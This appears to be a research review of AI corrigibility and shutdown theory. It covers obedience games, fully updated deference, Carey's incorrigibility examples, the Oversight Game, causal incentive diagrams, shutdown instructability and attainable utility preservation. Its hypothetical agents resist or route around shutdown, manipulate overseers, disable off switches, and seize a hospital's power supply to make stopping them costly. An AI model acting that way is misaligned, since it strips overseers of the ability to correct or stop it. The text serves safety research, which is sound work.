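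This can happen quickly. Suppose she errs 20% of the time, independently, and the same action keeps coming up. The robot starts with odds of 4 to 1 that the action is good. She is four times as likely to approve a good action as a harmful one, so a single approval raises the odds to 16 to 1. The probability of harm drops to about 0.06 and the tolerated error rate to about 11%. Her error rate is above that, so next time the robot acts without consulting her. If she said "stop" on that occasion, her answer would cancel her earlier approval and return the odds to 4 to 1, but the robot would still act at those odds.

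The robot has more reason to keep asking the human when new cases differ from old ones. For example, her approval of one deletion is weak evidence about whether she would approve one in a different folder.

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, prove a general version of this result for a robot that learns from orders. In each round, the human orders an action, and the robot either carries it out or does something else. Her reward is a weighted sum of the action's features, and only she knows the weights. In most of the analysis, the robot's action doesn't affect later rounds. Two quantities describe its behaviour:

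**obedience = probability that the robot does what she ordered**

**autonomy advantage = E[reward from the robot's action − reward from the ordered action]**

The best robot averages over the weights that could explain her orders so far and picks the best action for that average. Its autonomy advantage is never negative, because it could always have obeyed. Milli and colleagues prove that it obeys every order if and only if the human is rational, meaning that she always orders the best action. If she is rational, her latest order is the best action under every set of weights that fits her orders, so it is also the best on average. If she makes mistakes, the robot's estimate gradually approaches the true weights, and in the limit it obeys only optimal orders and replaces the rest with better actions.

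When the human is less rational, the robot can eventually improve more on blind obedience, but it takes longer to do so because her orders are noisier evidence of what she wants. In simulations with ten actions of ten features each, the robot became less obedient as its advantage over blind obedience grew.

On these assumptions, the human benefits from the fall in obedience. A robot that knows what she wants and sees her about to make a mistake serves her better by disobeying, and one that is sure of the right answer doesn't need to ask. Milli and colleagues accept this as a long-term aim, but they recommend that robots err on the side of obedience in the meantime, because a real robot's model of people will almost certainly contain mistakes.

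One such mistake is a missing feature. Suppose a delivery robot judges routes only by travel time, but its owner also wants quiet. When she orders the slow, quiet route, the robot can explain the order only as an error, so it takes the fast one. In the simulations, robots with missing features obeyed less than they should have and sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than they would have with the right model, but still did better than a robot that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues therefore suggest erring towards a model with too many features.

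A robot of this kind will follow an order only if the order is optimal under some weights that its model allows. In one example, three actions have the features (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). No choice of weights makes the middle action strictly better than both others. If the middle action were "stop", a robot with this model would have no reason to stop, however often the human told it to.

Milli and colleagues also propose a test for whether a robot's model is missing features. The robot in this test picks the weights that make the human's orders most probable. If any robot that acts on an estimate of the weights would obey her first order, this one would too, so with a good model it should nearly always agree with a first order. During a trial period, the robot obeys every order and records whether it would have agreed with each one had that order come first. If the rate of agreement is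 well below one, the robot concludes that its model is wrong and keeps obeying. With a trial period of ten orders, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing and just as well when they were not.

### Fully updated deference

A robot that can foresee its own learning may have a reason to resist shutdown even before it has learned anything. The blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes this objection from Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The post also reports a short exchange about it between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, whose centre at Berkeley works on assistance games.

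In an example based on the one in the post, an AI has narrowed what people want to either red paperclips or yellow staples, and thinks the two equally likely. It can produce 100 units of value if it picks the right one and nothing if it picks the wrong one. If people switch it off, they will pursue their own goals and reach 80 by the AI's measure. Guessing has an expected value of 50, so the AI would rather let people switch it off than guess. But it could also stay on, find out which one people want at a loss of 5, and then produce it, for a value of 95. In the gain from blocking, B has then risen from 50 to 95 while A is still 80, so the AI prefers to stay on. Its uncertainty still gives it a reason to question people, but no longer a reason to let them switch it off.

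If one of the two theories is true, people also end up with 95 rather than 80, and the AI was right to stay on. If people want neither paperclips nor staples, the AI still counts 95, but they get little or nothing. More observation cannot correct the mistake, because the AI assigns zero probability to every other theory.

Russell replies that no sensible prior would rule out the truth in this way. He adds that a small error would matter little. If the AI's final theory is slightly wrong about what people want, but acting on it still gives them 99.9% of the possible value, they will probably do far better than they could have unaided. He also points out that staying on to observe is itself an action. If people might object to it, for instance because it uses scarce resources, the AI has reason to ask about that too.

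Yudkowsky answers that an AI stops investigating when further evidence is no longer worth collecting, which may be long before it is certain. He expects any learning rule that people can now write down to stop far from human values. He also argues that a perfect rule would still not make the AI correctable. People would get what they wanted because the rule was right, and if it contained a mistake, the AI would not let them edit it.

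The post identifies the disagreement as whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that nothing can correct. Neither side offers evidence about how large the errors would be in practice. Russell's 99.9% and Yudkowsky's expectation of disaster are both assumptions. Yudkowsky's last point does not depend on the size of the error, though. An AI that has finished learning can be safe if its values are right, but people can no longer rely on its uncertainty to make it accept correction.

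### Carey's counterexamples

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a single programming error can produce an AI of this kind. In the paper's first game, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. The parameter θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. The human knows θ and tells the robot which action to take. There is a 0.1 probability that the robot's programmers have made a sign error, in which case it uses 2 + 52θ instead. The robot doesn't consider the possibility that its formula is wrong.

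The faulty robot values the risky action at 2 or 54, both more than 1, so it takes that action whatever she says. Even if it works out θ perfectly from her orders, it does the same. The best she can achieve is:

| Robot's formula | θ | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0 | 0.45 | 2 |
| Right | 1 | 0.45 | 1 |
| Faulty | 0 | 0.05 | 2 |
| Faulty | 1 | 0.05 | −50 |

The last row contributes −2.5 and the other three add up to 1.45. The average is therefore −1.05, so she would do better not to use the robot.

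In the next game, she can order a shutdown, worth 0, after the robot has started on the risky path but before it does any harm. This doesn't help, because by the faulty formula carrying on is worth at least 2 for either value of θ, so shutting down is never the best action. The robot assumes that people occasionally give orders at random, and it interprets her command as one of these.

A robot with a hard-wired rule to obey shutdown commands does better. The human in Carey's example can order the safe action first, then order a shutdown if the robot ends up on the risky path. The payoff is 1 with a working robot and 0 with a faulty one, for an average of 0.9. The rule works because it doesn't depend on the part of the robot that contains the error.

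The faulty robot can still get around the rule if a detour leads to the same outcome without passing the point where she can stop it. Carey tries two ways of removing this incentive through the reward. A large reward for shutting down makes the robot shut down even when its formula is right, so the robot achieves nothing. A simple version of utility indifference gives the robot the reward it would have expected from carrying on after it reached the button. This works if the detour lowers the robot's reward slightly but fails if the detour brings even a trivial gain, such as reusable parts from the button.

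The proofs in *Should Robots be Obedient?* assume that the robot's probabilities are correct given what it has seen, so they do not cover these games. Carey also describes a robot that would pass a trial period like the one Milli and colleagues propose. This robot records one good action and one bad action as the same action. When the human repeatedly chooses the good one, the robot predicts her choices perfectly, so it decides that its model is sound. It then starts acting for itself and always performs the bad one. If the good action were shutting down, the robot would permanently ignore commands to shut down.

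Carey's result depends on the numbers he chose. In the first game, the robot is worth using if the probability of a sign error is below about 6%. More generally, a shutdown button exists for cases where something else has gone wrong, so it shouldn't depend on the rest of the system being right. Carey recommends a small shutdown module that programmers can verify on its own. The robot would also need some incentive to keep the module, and none to remove or avoid it, even when its reward function is wrong. He leaves open how to build such a system, but thinks it feasible to describe one within the framework of assistance games.

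### The Oversight Game

*The Oversight Game*, by William Overman and Mohsen Bayati, starts with an AI that already has a fixed policy for its task, perhaps an unsafe one, and doesn't have to learn what people want. The model adds a second decision about when a person should check the AI's actions. In each round, the fixed policy proposes an action. The AI then chooses whether to play or ask, while the human chooses at the same time whether to trust or oversee. If the AI asks and the human oversees, she can replace the action or shut the AI down. In the other three cases, the proposed action goes ahead. She can't override an AI that plays, so she can affect what happens only if it asks.

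The main theorem concerns potential games, in which a single function Φ tracks what each player gains by changing policy alone. If the AI changes its policy and gains 3, Φ rises by 3, and the same holds for the human. Each player's value then splits into two parts:

**AI's value = Φ + U_AI, where U_AI depends only on the human's policy**

**Human's value = Φ + U_H, where U_H depends only on the AI's policy**

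The theorem also relies on what Overman and Bayati call the ask-burden assumption. Under this assumption, U_H does not fall when the AI switches from asking to playing, so the human gets no separate benefit from being asked.

Suppose the AI makes this switch in one situation and gains by it, while the human's policy stays the same. U_AI has not changed, so Φ must have risen by the AI's full gain. The human's value changes by the rise in Φ plus the change in U_H. Neither is negative, so her value cannot fall. The same argument applies to a series of such switches if each one benefits the AI.

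The simplest way to satisfy both assumptions is to give the players identical rewards. The result then holds by construction, because the two values are the same number, so anything that raises one raises the other. The theorem is more informative for games in which the players' interests differ.

Overman and Bayati offer one, in which the human can correct the AI only by shutting it down. Shutdown is worth 0 to both players, and only the human bears the burden of each question. The human is assumed to value the proposed action at least as highly as the AI does. They prove that the ask-burden assumption holds here, but the proof relies on this being a potential game. In a one-round version, that is true only if both players value the action equally. (Changing one player's move at a time through all four combinations returns Φ to its starting value, so the gains along the way must sum to zero.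 Here they sum to the AI's value for the action minus the human's.) The conclusion still holds for a simpler reason. If the AI values an action positively, the human, by assumption, values it at least as much.

If the action were worth 5 to the AI and −20 to the human, the AI would gain by not asking and the human would lose. The theorem does not cover this case, because the game is not a potential game. The potential condition therefore excludes the kind of conflict in which people would most want a guarantee.

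The ask-burden assumption can also fail. Suppose an action is worth 2 to both players, the human would wrongly stop it half the time if asked, and she values being consulted at 3. If the AI acts without asking, it gains 1 on average. The human also gains 1 from the action but loses the 3 from being consulted, so she is 2 worse off.

Another result covers players whose rewards are nearly the same. Each player receives a shared reward plus a private part that is never larger than k in either direction. With a discount factor γ, the private parts can move each player's total value by at most k/(1 − γ) from the shared value. The comparison between asking and playing uses this limit four times, twice for each player. If the AI gains by playing, the human therefore loses at most

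**4k/(1 − γ)**

which is 400k when γ is 0.99. If her reward in each round lies between 0 and 1, she can never have more than 100 in total, so the bound is of no use once k reaches 0.25. The worst case arises when a single decision not to ask changes the rewards in every later round, as an irreversible mistake might. If the effects last only ten rounds, she can lose at most 40k.

### Lava and software tools

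Overman and Bayati's experiments use a shared reward that subtracts a large penalty for each unsafe action and small penalties for asking and overseeing. They prove that, if any safe pair of policies exists, the safe pair with the least oversight is stable. Neither player can reduce the penalties for asking and overseeing by changing only its own policy without causing an unsafe action.

A shared reward doesn't guarantee that the players will find this pair. Suppose an unsafe action loses 50, asking and overseeing each lose 0.1, and oversight prevents the unsafe action if the AI asks. If the AI plays and the human trusts, they lose 50, but neither can do better by changing only their own choice. Asking a human who always trusts just loses another 0.1, and so does overseeing an AI that never asks. The players can get out of this situation if they sometimes experiment. With these numbers, the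 AI does better to ask before an unsafe action if the human oversees more than 0.2% of the time.

The penalties in this example come from Lavaland, the first experiment, which also subtracted 0.05 for every step. A program learned to cross a grid of 120 squares efficiently, and the researchers then put lava in three places on its route. They added two players that learned, one when to ask and the other, standing in for the human, when to oversee. The overseer could recognise danger but didn't know the way to the goal, so each correction was a random safe move. Violations fell from about 15% to zero within 2,500 rounds of training. Both players began by intervening about half the time and ended at 28.2%, mostly near the lava. When the researchers gave the players different penalties for asking and overseeing, the players intervened at different rates, but violations still fell to zero.

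The second experiment used 144 tasks in which an assistant operates software tools based on vague instructions. In one, a user wants to place a first trade on a cryptocurrency exchange but doesn't say what to buy or how much. Two copies of a language model with about 30 billion parameters learned separately, one as the AI and the other as the human. On 30 tasks not used in training, the average reward rose from about −20 to 8.4.

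| | AI asks | "Human" oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Risky steps | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| Safe steps | 3.9% | 2.7% |

The descriptions of the steps did not label the risky ones, so the models had to recognise them. But the rules of the experiment guaranteed that whenever the AI asked about a risky step and the other model oversaw it, the task moved on safely or ended without harm. The experiment therefore tests whether two models can learn when to use a reliable check. Overman and Bayati leave tests with real human overseers to future work.

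A person who missed some of the dangers might not change the result much. Even the mildest risk in these tasks has an expected loss of 12.6 (0.7 × 18), while asking and oversight together lose only 6, so oversight would be worthwhile if it prevented about half the harm. A person who stopped harmless tasks could do more to discourage the AI from asking, because a halted task earns at most 9 and a completed one earns 30.

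## Human instructions as variables in a causal diagram

Most results about the games above depend on how the overseer chooses her moves. A causal diagram treats her instruction as one variable among several and requires fewer assumptions. Its arrows alone can sometimes show that an agent has nothing to gain by influencing her instruction.

### Nodes and arrows

A causal influence diagram has three kinds of node. Decision nodes are the agent's choices, utility nodes are what it tries to maximise, and chance nodes are everything else, including the human's request. An arrow from one node to another means the first directly affects the second. An arrow into a decision node means the agent observes the node at the arrow's start before choosing. The arrows never form a loop.

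To calculate anything, an analyst also needs a rule for each chance and utility node that determines its value from the nodes pointing to it and some random factors. The agent's policy supplies the rules for the decision nodes. The do() operation replaces a node's rule with a fixed value, which removes the arrows into that node and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

### Instrumental control incentives

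Suppose an agent decides whether to talk a user out of stopping it. The decision (D) affects her request (H), which affects the agent's reward (U), so the diagram contains the path D → H → U. Talking her out of it may also take effort, which adds a direct arrow from D to U.

Everitt and colleagues separate these two effects by imagining that the agent has two copies of its decision. One copy affects the world only through a chosen variable X, and the other affects it in every other way. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on X if changing the first copy alone would change its expected utility. In symbols, for every optimal policy there is some alternative decision d such that

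**E[U, with X as it would be under d] ≠ E[U]**

where both averages take account of what the agent has observed.

For example, let running undisturbed be worth 10 and a stop be worth 0. Persuading the user lowers the probability of a stop request from 0.5 to 0.1 but uses up 6 units of reward. Leaving her alone is then worth 5 and persuading her is worth 9 − 6 = 3, so the optimal policy is to leave her alone. But if only her request changed to what it would have been after persuasion, the agent's expected utility would rise from 5 to 9. The agent therefore has an instrumental control incentive on the request, even though acting on it would lower its expected utility. The definition includes only the product q × (B − A) from the formula for the gain from blocking, here 0.4 × 10 = 4, and leaves out c, the reward that persuasion uses up.

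A diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if it has a directed path from the decision through X to utility. The path is necessary because, without it, either the decision cannot affect X or X cannot affect utility, so changing the first copy of the decision does not change utility.

For the other half, *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) constructs a model from any diagram that has the path. Every variable along the path copies the one before it, and every other variable is 0. Utility then equals the decision, so the agent's best choice is 1. If X behaved as though the agent had chosen 0, utility would fall from 1 to 0, so the agent has the incentive.

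This construction also shows that a path doesn't prove the real system has the incentive. "Admits" means that at least one model with these arrows has it, but a different model may describe the real system. The table below varies only the value of being stopped. Persuasion takes no effort and again lowers the probability of a request from 0.5 to 0.1.

| Value of being stopped | Leave her alone | Persuade her | Effect through her request |
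|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 9 | +4 |
| 9 | 9.5 | 9.9 | +0.4 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 12 | 11 | 10.2 | −0.8 |

All four rows have the same diagram. In the third, the agent has no incentive. In the last, it has one by the formal definition, but that incentive gives it a reason not to discourage her requests. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their graphical results cannot be used to compare the strength of incentives.

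The test also doesn't distinguish manipulation from help. A warehouse robot that warns its operator about a broken bracket changes her instruction and benefits when she prevents an accident, so the causal path from its warning to its benefit runs through her instruction, as it does in manipulation. A designer who removes that path also removes the robot's incentive to warn her.

A missing path is more informative, because it rules out the incentive in every model with those arrows, though only for the variable in question. Carey and colleagues warn that ruling out an incentive means little in practice if another variable acts as a proxy. A chatbot might have no incentive to influence a user's request to stop but a strong incentive to influence her mood. If cheerful users rarely ask to stop, the chatbot will behave much as if it were trying to prevent requests.

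The definition covers a single decision. When an agent acts repeatedly, the analyst can hold all the other decisions fixed or treat the whole policy as one decision. Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe drawbacks of both approaches in *Incentives from a causal perspective*. Holding the other decisions fixed can mislead because other decision-makers adapt. For instance, a user who learns that a chatbot has become more persuasive may trust it less, and a diagram with a fixed rule for her request would miss this. Treating the policy as one decision works only with a single agent, and it no longer shows which decision an incentive belongs to.

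### Cutting the path to the request

As in Carey and Everitt's chatbot example, the agent makes one decision, D₁, before the human's request H and another, D₂, after it. The second affects whether the system shuts down, S, and S affects the agent's reward R:

**D₁ → H → D₂ → S → R**

The path from D₁ to R passes through the human's request, H, so the agent may gain by influencing that request. The agent may also have a reason to ignore a request, because of the shorter path D₂ → S → R. Designers have to address both possible incentives.

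The indifference methods remove the first path, which runs from D₁ through H to the agent's objective, by having the agent choose D₁ as if it could not affect H. Under utility indifference the agent assumes that no shutdown request will come, while under causal indifference it gives weight to both possible requests. The separate utility function for shutdown deals with the second path.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, extend this approach to any part of the world that they call delicate. A delicate variable is one for which designers find it hard to specify a reward and which an agent could easily harm by deliberate action. A person's political beliefs might be an example. Their method has three steps:

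1. Choose a default action for the agent.
2. Work out how the delicate variable would develop after the default action.
3. Score every other action as if the delicate variable developed in that same way, but count all its other effects as usual.

If the request is the delicate variable in the persuasion example and leaving the user alone is the default, the probability of a request is 0.5 in every calculation. If a stop is worth 0, persuasion scores 5 minus any effort it takes. That is no better than leaving the user alone, so the agent has no reason to try it. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the new objective creates no instrumental control incentive on the delicate variable, because its corresponding diagram has no path from the action to that variable.

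One example of a path-specific objective involves an agent whose goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts. The short route gives a reward of 10, but a person is standing in the way. The long route gives a reward of 1. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short route. An agent with a path-specific objective evaluates its plans as if the person will stay put, so it takes the long route. If it knocks the person into the river by accident, it then takes the short route, which is now clear. The agent does not use the person's position as a means to its goal, but it still responds when that position changes.

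Designers can set the default by simulating a policy they trust, using a rule for how the variable normally changes, or freezing the variable at its present value. Freezing works for the ice cream, but it is a poor choice for a shutdown request. Until somebody asks the agent to stop, the frozen value is "carry on", so the agent plans as if nobody ever will ask. Like an agent with utility indifference, it then has no reason to keep the off switch working.

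Path-specific objectives are also hard to calculate. When effects unfold over more than one step, experiments alone cannot separate the effects along different paths. Designers also need a simulator or further assumptions about how the variables depend on each other.

A more basic limitation is that an agent can change a variable without having any incentive to do so. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method in a simulation of content recommendation, where users become more interested in whatever topics they see. The path-specific objective slowed but did not stop the drift in users' preferences, without a meaningful loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift. The method makes an agent safe only if the delicate variable is "stable", meaning that side effects are unlikely to harm it, and Farquhar and colleagues think stability is hard to prove.

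A person's readiness to switch off a machine may not be stable in this sense. For example, a chatbot that is absorbing for good reasons could still make users lose track of time and forget to switch it off.

### The shutdown problem

Incentives therefore cannot guarantee that people stay in control. Carey and Everitt look for a guarantee in the agent's behaviour instead. Their shutdown problem uses the same five-node chain, except that the final node is the human's utility U and the diagram may contain other variables.

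The diagram has separate variables for the agent's decision to obey, D₂, and the shutdown itself, S, because the decision does not always determine whether shutdown occurs. The agent may decide to stop after it has already built subagents that keep running, so the system as a whole does not shut down. Or the human may unplug the agent, which stops it whatever it decides. Modified-action MDPs similarly distinguish the action an agent chooses from the one it executes.

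Carey and Everitt call a policy beneficial if the human's expected utility under it is at least 0, where 0 is whatever level she regards as neutral. They look for conditions that guarantee this and arrive at three:

- **Obedience.** P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. If the request were "shut down", for whatever reason, the system would certainly shut down.
- **Vigilance.** The human asks for a shutdown whenever, judging by what she can see, she should expect less from the agent's policy than from a shutdown. The agent's policy must ensure that this holds with probability 1.
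- **Caution.** E[U, with S set to 0] ≥ 0. Shutting the system down would not leave her below the neutral level on average.

A policy that meets all three is shutdown instructable.

To prove that such a policy is beneficial, sort the situations the human might face by what she can see in each. In some, she is certain to ask for a shutdown. By obedience the system shuts down, so she gets exactly what a shutdown would give her. In the rest, she might let the agent carry on. If a shutdown were better for her there, this would be a lapse in vigilance, so her expected utility must be at least what a shutdown would give. She therefore does at least as well as with a shutdown in every situation, and so also on average:

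**E[U] ≥ E[U, with S set to 0] ≥ 0**

The second inequality is caution.

If any one of the conditions fails, the result can fail too. Suppose an agent is about to do something worth −50 to the human, and stopping it is worth 0. If the agent is disobedient, it carries on after she asks it to stop, and she gets −50. If the agent hides its plan, it removes her vigilance, so she never asks it to stop and also gets −50.

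Caution covers a third possibility, in which the agent makes stopping it worse than letting it continue. Suppose the agent first takes over a hospital's power supply, so that stopping it would now be worth −100. A vigilant human lets it continue, because that is worth −50. The agent has deceived nobody, and it has not disobeyed the human, who never asks it to stop.

The guarantee is limited in two ways. First, caution only requires shutdown to be good enough on average, so an agent could still make itself indispensable in some situations if shutting it down were good enough in others. Suppose a shutdown is worth +100 in half of all situations and −100 in the other half. The agent counts as cautious, but in the second half the human may have to accept anything better than −100. Second, vigilance permits unnecessary shutdowns. A human who always asks the agent to stop is perfectly vigilant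 but gets no work out of it. The more she knows about what the agent will do, the fewer unnecessary shutdowns she needs to request.

### A chatbot that does the opposite

In Carey and Everitt's chatbot example, the policy that neither manipulates the user nor disobeys her has an expected utility of 1/2. This figure would result, for example, if half of users value the conversation at 1 and half at −1, a shutdown is worth 0, and users who aren't manipulated ask for a shutdown exactly when they dislike the conversation. The chatbot then continues with the first half and stops with the second, for an average of (1 + 0)/2.

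A chatbot could also manipulate users into asking for the opposite of what they want, and then do the opposite of what they ask. A user who dislikes the conversation tells it to continue, and it shuts down. A user who enjoys the conversation tells it to stop, and it continues. The two reversals cancel, so the average is again 1/2.

The second chatbot isn't obedient, because it would keep running if the analyst set the request to "shut down". But it does shut down whenever that is better for the user, a property Carey and Everitt call shutdown alignment. Every shutdown instructable policy is also shutdown aligned, and the proof above shows that a cautious, shutdown aligned policy is beneficial too. Shutdown alignment also has the practical advantage of not requiring constant supervision.

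The difference appears when the user's values change. Suppose she now cares only whether the chatbot does what she asks, and gets 1 if it does and −1 if it doesn't. Her requests stay the same.

| Policy | Original values | Wants only to be obeyed |
|---|---|---|
| Respect and obey | 1/2 | 1 |
| Manipulate and invert | 1/2 | −1 |
| Always shut down | 0 | 0 |

The inverting chatbot now does worse than no chatbot at all. It helped her only because its assumption about what she wanted was right, and she cannot use her instructions to correct it when that assumption becomes wrong. Carey and Everitt therefore prefer instructability to alignment, and they connect the difference to a property called non-obstruction.

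The inverting chatbot also shows that it isn't enough for an agent to respond to its instructions. Everitt and colleagues say an agent has a response incentive on a variable if every optimal policy responds to some change in that variable, and they suggest that an AI system should have one on its shutdown button. The inverting chatbot responds to every request, but in the wrong direction. A diagram can show that a response incentive is possible, but not whether the response will be the right one.

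Uncertainty can turn alignment into something close to instructability. Carey and Everitt prove that a shutdown aligned policy is weakly shutdown instructable if

- the agent doesn't shut down every time;
- its own decision settles whether the system shuts down;
- it is cautious;
- whenever a shutdown request or a lapse in vigilance is possible, nothing the agent observes can rule out that a shutdown is what the human needs.

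"Weakly" means that the policy obeys every request that occurs, but might not obey one that the agent has prevented. The reasoning resembles that of the off-switch game. If the agent can never be sure that it should continue, ignoring a request always risks continuing when it should have stopped. The result does not apply to the inverting chatbot because it can work out from the request exactly what the user wants.

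### What the algorithms guarantee

Carey and Everitt apply their definitions to three older proposals and a new one. The third column gives the main conditions of each result.

| Algorithm | Resulting policy | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | Weakly instructable | Planning as if no request will come keeps the human vigilant and leaves the agent able to obey; both requests are always possible; every policy is cautious |
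| Causal indifference | Instructable | The method's optimal policies keep the human vigilant and are cautious; some obedient policy exists |
| Assistance game | Aligned | The agent learns her values for certain, controls shutdown and knows what she has seen; she never asks for an unnecessary shutdown |
| Constrained optimisation | Instructable | Some policy is obedient, vigilant and cautious, and the agent can tell which |

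In both indifference results, the agent loses k if it fails to shut down after a request, and k must outweigh anything it could gain by continuing. Suppose the most it can expect from its task is 10, and some policy would leave it running after 1% of requests. The proof for causal indifference then requires k to be above 2 × 10/0.01 = 2,000. Since the model has finitely many policies, some value of k is large enough for all of them.

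Utility indifference requires a stronger assumption about the agent's ability to obey than causal indifference does. An agent with utility indifference does not prepare for a request, so the result requires the assumption that its first decision leaves obedience possible. Causal indifference leads the agent to prepare, so it is enough that some obedient policy exists.

Both results also assume that an agent indifferent to the request will keep the human vigilant. This is a strong assumption, and Carey and Everitt give an example where it fails. An agent can manipulate an operator, who may then fail to ask for a shutdown that she wants. The manipulation also brings the agent some reward that does not depend on her request. Indifference removes only the incentive to influence the request, so both kinds of indifferent agent still manipulate her for this reward. When she misses a shutdown she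 wanted, her utility is −4. Her average utility is −1/4, so she would have done better to switch the agent off at the start.

Assistance games fail in a different example. An operator wants one of three actions, each equally likely, and the agent gains a little by manipulating her. Manipulation shifts her answer to either the next or the previous action on the list, and the agent believes one of these shifts is more likely. It manipulates her and then corrects for that shift. The result is slightly better than 2/3 if the agent is right about the shift, but −2/3, worse than a shutdown, if it is wrong. An honest, obedient agent gets 2/3 in both cases because it does not need to know how manipulation works.

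The new algorithm, constrained optimisation, maximises any reward function subject to obedience, vigilance and caution. By definition, it produces an instructable policy as long as one exists. The constraints are hard to check because vigilance and caution both refer to the human's true utility. Designers who knew that utility could tell the agent to maximise it and would need her instructions much less. Carey and Everitt recognise this, and treat their definitions as a target for methods that need less knowledge. AI advisers could help the human stay vigilant by debating a plan in front of her, or the agent could do so by learning to explain the consequences of its plans. Penalties on large or irreversible effects could make the agent more cautious.

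No such method is likely to ensure vigilance with probability 1, but for fixed values the guarantee weakens only gradually as lapses become more likely. Suppose an obedient, cautious agent leaves the human in a situation where she fails to ask for a needed shutdown 1% of the time, and each lapse leaves her with 50 less utility than a shutdown would. Her expected utility is then at most 0.5 below the value of a shutdown. This guarantee gives little reassurance if a single lapse could be catastrophic.

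Obedience does not depend on the human's values, but it requires a definition of shutdown. Cutting the power to a system that runs an electricity network could be dangerous, and would achieve little if the system had already handed its work to other agents. Carey and Everitt suggest that a proper shutdown should end the system's influence on the world and responsibly return control to the user.

### Incentives and intentions

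Soares and colleagues' rule against attempted manipulation is about what an agent intends. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) defines intention within causal influence diagrams and compares it with the instrumental control incentive. It proves that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a directed path runs from its decision through that outcome to its utility. If there is no such path, the agent has neither an instrumental control incentive over the outcome nor an intention to cause it.

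The two concepts still differ. The definition of the incentive refers to every optimal policy. An intention belongs to an agent with a particular policy, which need not be optimal, and concerns an outcome the agent actually causes. In the earlier example where persuasion used up 6 units of reward, an optimal agent has the incentive but leaves the user alone, so it does not intentionally talk her out of anything.

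Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner use a related test of intent, based on whether the agent would have acted differently if its decision could not affect the variable. Suppose one chatbot flatters users only because this makes them less likely to ask it to stop. It would not flatter them if flattery had no effect on those requests. A second chatbot flatters users because they then write longer messages, which increases its reward. It would flatter them even if this had no effect on their requests, so by this test it does not intend to influence the requests.

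Both chatbots leave users less likely to stop them. The second is like the indifferent agent that manipulated its operator for an unrelated reward. It would satisfy a rule against intentional interference with shutdown requests, but Carey and Everitt's definition can still exclude it, because a user is not vigilant if the chatbot's flattery has made them miss a needed shutdown.

The definition is more permissive in other cases. An instructable agent could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, as long as they would still be better off letting it continue. It could even manipulate someone into being vigilant. It cannot use deception or threats to escape a shutdown that its human overseer needs, but it can deliberately influence her mood, her preferences and her instructions about other matters.

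## Attainable utility and human power

A shutdown instructable agent stops when its overseer asks, but until then it may change what people are able to do. Several models measure such changes directly by calculating how well someone could achieve each of many goals from a given position. An agent's or person's attainable utility for a goal is the best result they could reach for it, and POWER is an average of attainable utility over a range of goals. The models differ in whose attainable utility they measure, which matters because an agent can keep all its own abilities while taking away someone else's.

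### Attainable utility preservation

Designers who correct a faulty reward function may be too late if the agent has already done something irreversible, such as breaking expensive equipment. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, proposed a penalty for actions that change what the agent could still achieve. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, his doctoral thesis, gives the agent this reward for taking action a in state s:

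**R(s, a) − λ × (sum of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|)/(sum of Qᵢ(s, ∅))**

R is the reward function the designers wrote, which may be wrong. Each Qᵢ is the agent's attainable utility for one auxiliary goal after the action in brackets, and ∅ means doing nothing for one step. The sums run over all the auxiliary goals. Dividing by the second sum makes the size of the penalty independent of the units of the auxiliary rewards, and λ sets the penalty's weight.

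Suppose an agent has two auxiliary goals, worth 10 and 6 if it does nothing. Pushing a crate into a corner, where it gets stuck for good, leaves them worth 10 and 2. The penalty is λ × 4/16, or about 0.17 with Turner's default λ of 0.67, so the agent walks around the crate unless pushing it gains more than 0.17.

The auxiliary goals don't have to resemble what the designers want. In Turner's experiments, each of 30 auxiliary goals gave every state a random reward between 0 and 1, and further tests showed that five such goals were enough. He thinks this is because an agent's abilities to achieve different goals tend to rise and fall together. Breaking a machine, for example, makes every goal that needs it harder to achieve, probably including the goal the designers should have specified.

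Turner compares each action with doing nothing at that moment because two other comparisons produce odd behaviour. An agent that compares the world with its starting state has a reason to stop changes that were going to happen anyway. In one test, such an agent blocked a pallet on its way to a worker. Another agent compared the world with one in which it had never acted. It rescued a vase from the end of a conveyor belt, collected the reward, and put the vase back on the belt to be destroyed.

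Turner penalizes increases in attainable utility as well as decreases, to discourage the agent from escaping shutdown. An agent that would be switched off if it did nothing has low attainable utility for almost every goal, and escaping shutdown would raise it. A penalty on decreases alone would not discourage the escape. The penalty on decreases also gives the agent a reason not to shut itself down.

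### The test with an off switch

Turner tested this in a small gridworld where the agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal. The environment shuts the agent down unless it disables an off switch within the first two steps. The agent can't reach the goal without disabling the switch, so the best outcome is that it leaves the switch alone and fails at its task. Turner used four other gridworlds to check whether the agent would push a crate into a corner, bump into a person, put back a rescued vase or block a pallet.

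| Agent | Leaves the switch alone | Other tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | No | 2 of 4 |
| AUP, planning ahead | Yes | 4 of 4 |
| AUP, Q-learning without planning | No | 4 of 4 |
| AUP, penalising only decreases | No | 4 of 4 |
| AUP, compared with the starting state | No | 3 of 4 |
| AUP, compared with never having acted | Yes | 3 of 4 |

The version without planning fails because shutdown is still a step away when the agent compares disabling the switch with doing nothing. Suppose a single auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 per step while the agent is running, with Turner's discount factor of 0.996. Disabling the switch now gives an attainable utility of 250, and doing nothing gives 249 because the agent could still disable the switch on the next step. The difference is only 1, so the penalty is about 0.003.

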